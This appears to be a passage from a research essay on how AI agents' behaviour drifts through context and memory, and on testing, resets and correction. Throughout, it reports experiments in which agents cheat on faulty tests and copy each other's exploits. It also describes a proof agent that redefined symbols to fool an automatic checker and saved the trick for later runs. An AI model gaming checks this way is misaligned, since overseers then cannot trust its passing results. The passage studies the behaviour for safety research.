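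The 94% and 4% figures come from teams of agents working together, so the agents that encountered a cheat may have differed from the others, for example by having a problem on which cheating was easier. Vaid avoided this weakness in other experiments by planting the cheat in the file and changing one thing at a time. In one of them, a single accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96%.

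The starting rate of 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid found that most of the difference came from one sentence telling teams that a program would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Of the 68 agents given that sentence, 30 cheated without an example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 agents who weren't given it. The first cheats could therefore come from the wording of the task, before any agent had influenced another.

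An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may show the agent a method that works. Vaid's results support both explanations. Changing only the label altered how many agents copied the same code, which points to permission. But many agents copied rejected cheats, and showing lone agents a working cheat with no named author raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, which points to the method.

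The effect varied between models. Among gpt-4.1 agents, 9% cheated without an example and 86% did so with one accepted cheat in the file. The same change raised gpt-5.6-terra's rate from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could read an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could read the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the total share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. With warnings, it reached only 12%.

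The planted cheater can't explain all of this. It had six neighbours among the 191 agents that were free to choose, so in the first round it could have directly influenced only about 3% of them, yet 11% cheated. A separate control experiment suggests that reading about honest teammates' failures also led agents to cheat. When agents could read that six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, but none did when the file was empty. The spread also depended on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem that Vaid used in the networks.

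Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much they influenced one another. Vaid removed this uncertainty by planting the cheat, but that method doesn't show how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work.

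### What testing before release can cover

Each test of a system with memory covers only one input history. A system that receives 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Checking a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years. Even with only two versions of each message, Salmani and Lewis could follow every possible conversation for only 11 messages after the opening request, which made 2,048 paths.

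Testers don't need to try every history if they know which ones the system treats alike. After 100 tosses, the coin counter can be in only 101 states, one for each possible number of heads, so 101 tests cover all its forecasts at that point. But testers can rely on this only if they know that the counter ignores the order of the tosses. A trained LSTM may keep traces of the order, and nobody has a complete list of the differences that a large language model ignores.

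Testers can instead check a random sample of conversations. If 3,000 produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A service with a million daily conversations could still have up to 1,000 failures a day. The estimate also applies only to conversations like those in the sample. Testing short chats reveals little about how a system will behave by its fiftieth reply, and testing DeepMind's agent only with good guides would not have shown how it responded to a bad one.

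Developers can learn more from a test by choosing the history carefully. Vaid recommends letting agents read other agents' graded work during safety tests, because a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat often in a team. OpenAI selected conversations that were likely to go wrong, which is a good way to find faults but can't give the failure rate in everyday use. Copying the context of a real session, as Ding and colleagues did, lets testers try many questions from the same starting point.

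### Resets and memories that survive them

A reset returns a system to a state its developers can test thoroughly, and a session limit restricts how far it can move from that state. If each input is yes or no, a limit of five inputs allows only 32 complete histories. Bing's limit kept conversations short enough for testers to sample them at full length, though real messages vary too much for exhaustive testing. The same limit would be useless for an agent like Kimi K3, which worked on a chip design for 48 hours.

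Compressing the context is less effective against drift than clearing it. Coding software often replaces older text with a summary when the context fills up. Ding and colleagues examined 169 such events and found that the models' drift changed by only 0.03 points on average.

A reset also does not clear anything stored outside the context. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, even though the new problem's team file was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. Starting afresh therefore removed most of the effect, even though the new agent had the notes.

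Notes can affect later behaviour much more if an agent saves a cheat in them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One discovered that it could change the meaning of the symbols in a theorem, so that an unproven statement became trivially true and the automatic checker accepted it. The agent recorded this in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The system also automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones. Clearing one agent's context would have left both the saved note and the library entries in place.

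Consumer assistants can also carry information between conversations. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) points out that ChatGPT's ability to refer to earlier chats makes it harder to keep safeguards consistent.

A system that forgets earlier chats can also miss danger, such as when someone reveals an intention to hurt another person in one chat and asks an innocent-looking question in the next. OpenAI's May 2026 update therefore introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about serious risks. The software keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the updates improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some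 contained errors, which could affect later conversations until the summaries expired.

### Correcting a model without retraining it

Models that pick up bad habits from their context can also be corrected immediately through it. When one of an agent's six teammates had cheated and the file carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. The timing of the warning mattered, though, since 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the file already labelled the cheat as accepted. Ding and colleagues restored almost all their models' usual style by inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens. The content of that exchange may not have mattered much, since an unrelated one with the same structure worked just as well in tests of whether models followed formatting instructions.

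Openness to correction is useful only if a model can tell good corrections from bad ones. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 language models on medical questions. When a model had first declined to choose an answer, it switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50% of the time. If a model switches equally often in both cases, its switches are right only as often as the suggestions are, so when most suggestions are wrong, most of its switches make things worse.

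Training can make models less likely to pick up bad habits in use. OpenAI's results after retraining are one example, and Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to copy cheats may be another, although Vaid tested only one Anthropic model. Vaid also cites another group's finding that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so resistance in one setting may not carry over to others. Developers can also intervene while a model runs, without changing its weights. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a method that limits how far a model's internal activity can move away from its usual assistant character. In case studies, this reduced harmful replies, including in conversations that had gone wrong without the user intending it.

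Making a model harder to influence isn't always an improvement. DeepMind's guided agent was already very stable in one respect, because it kept following its guide despite repeated penalties. An agent that ignored all guides would have avoided those penalties but lost the benefit of good guides. To learn when to stop following a guide, DeepMind's agent would have needed to practice with both good and bad guides and be rewarded for telling them apart.
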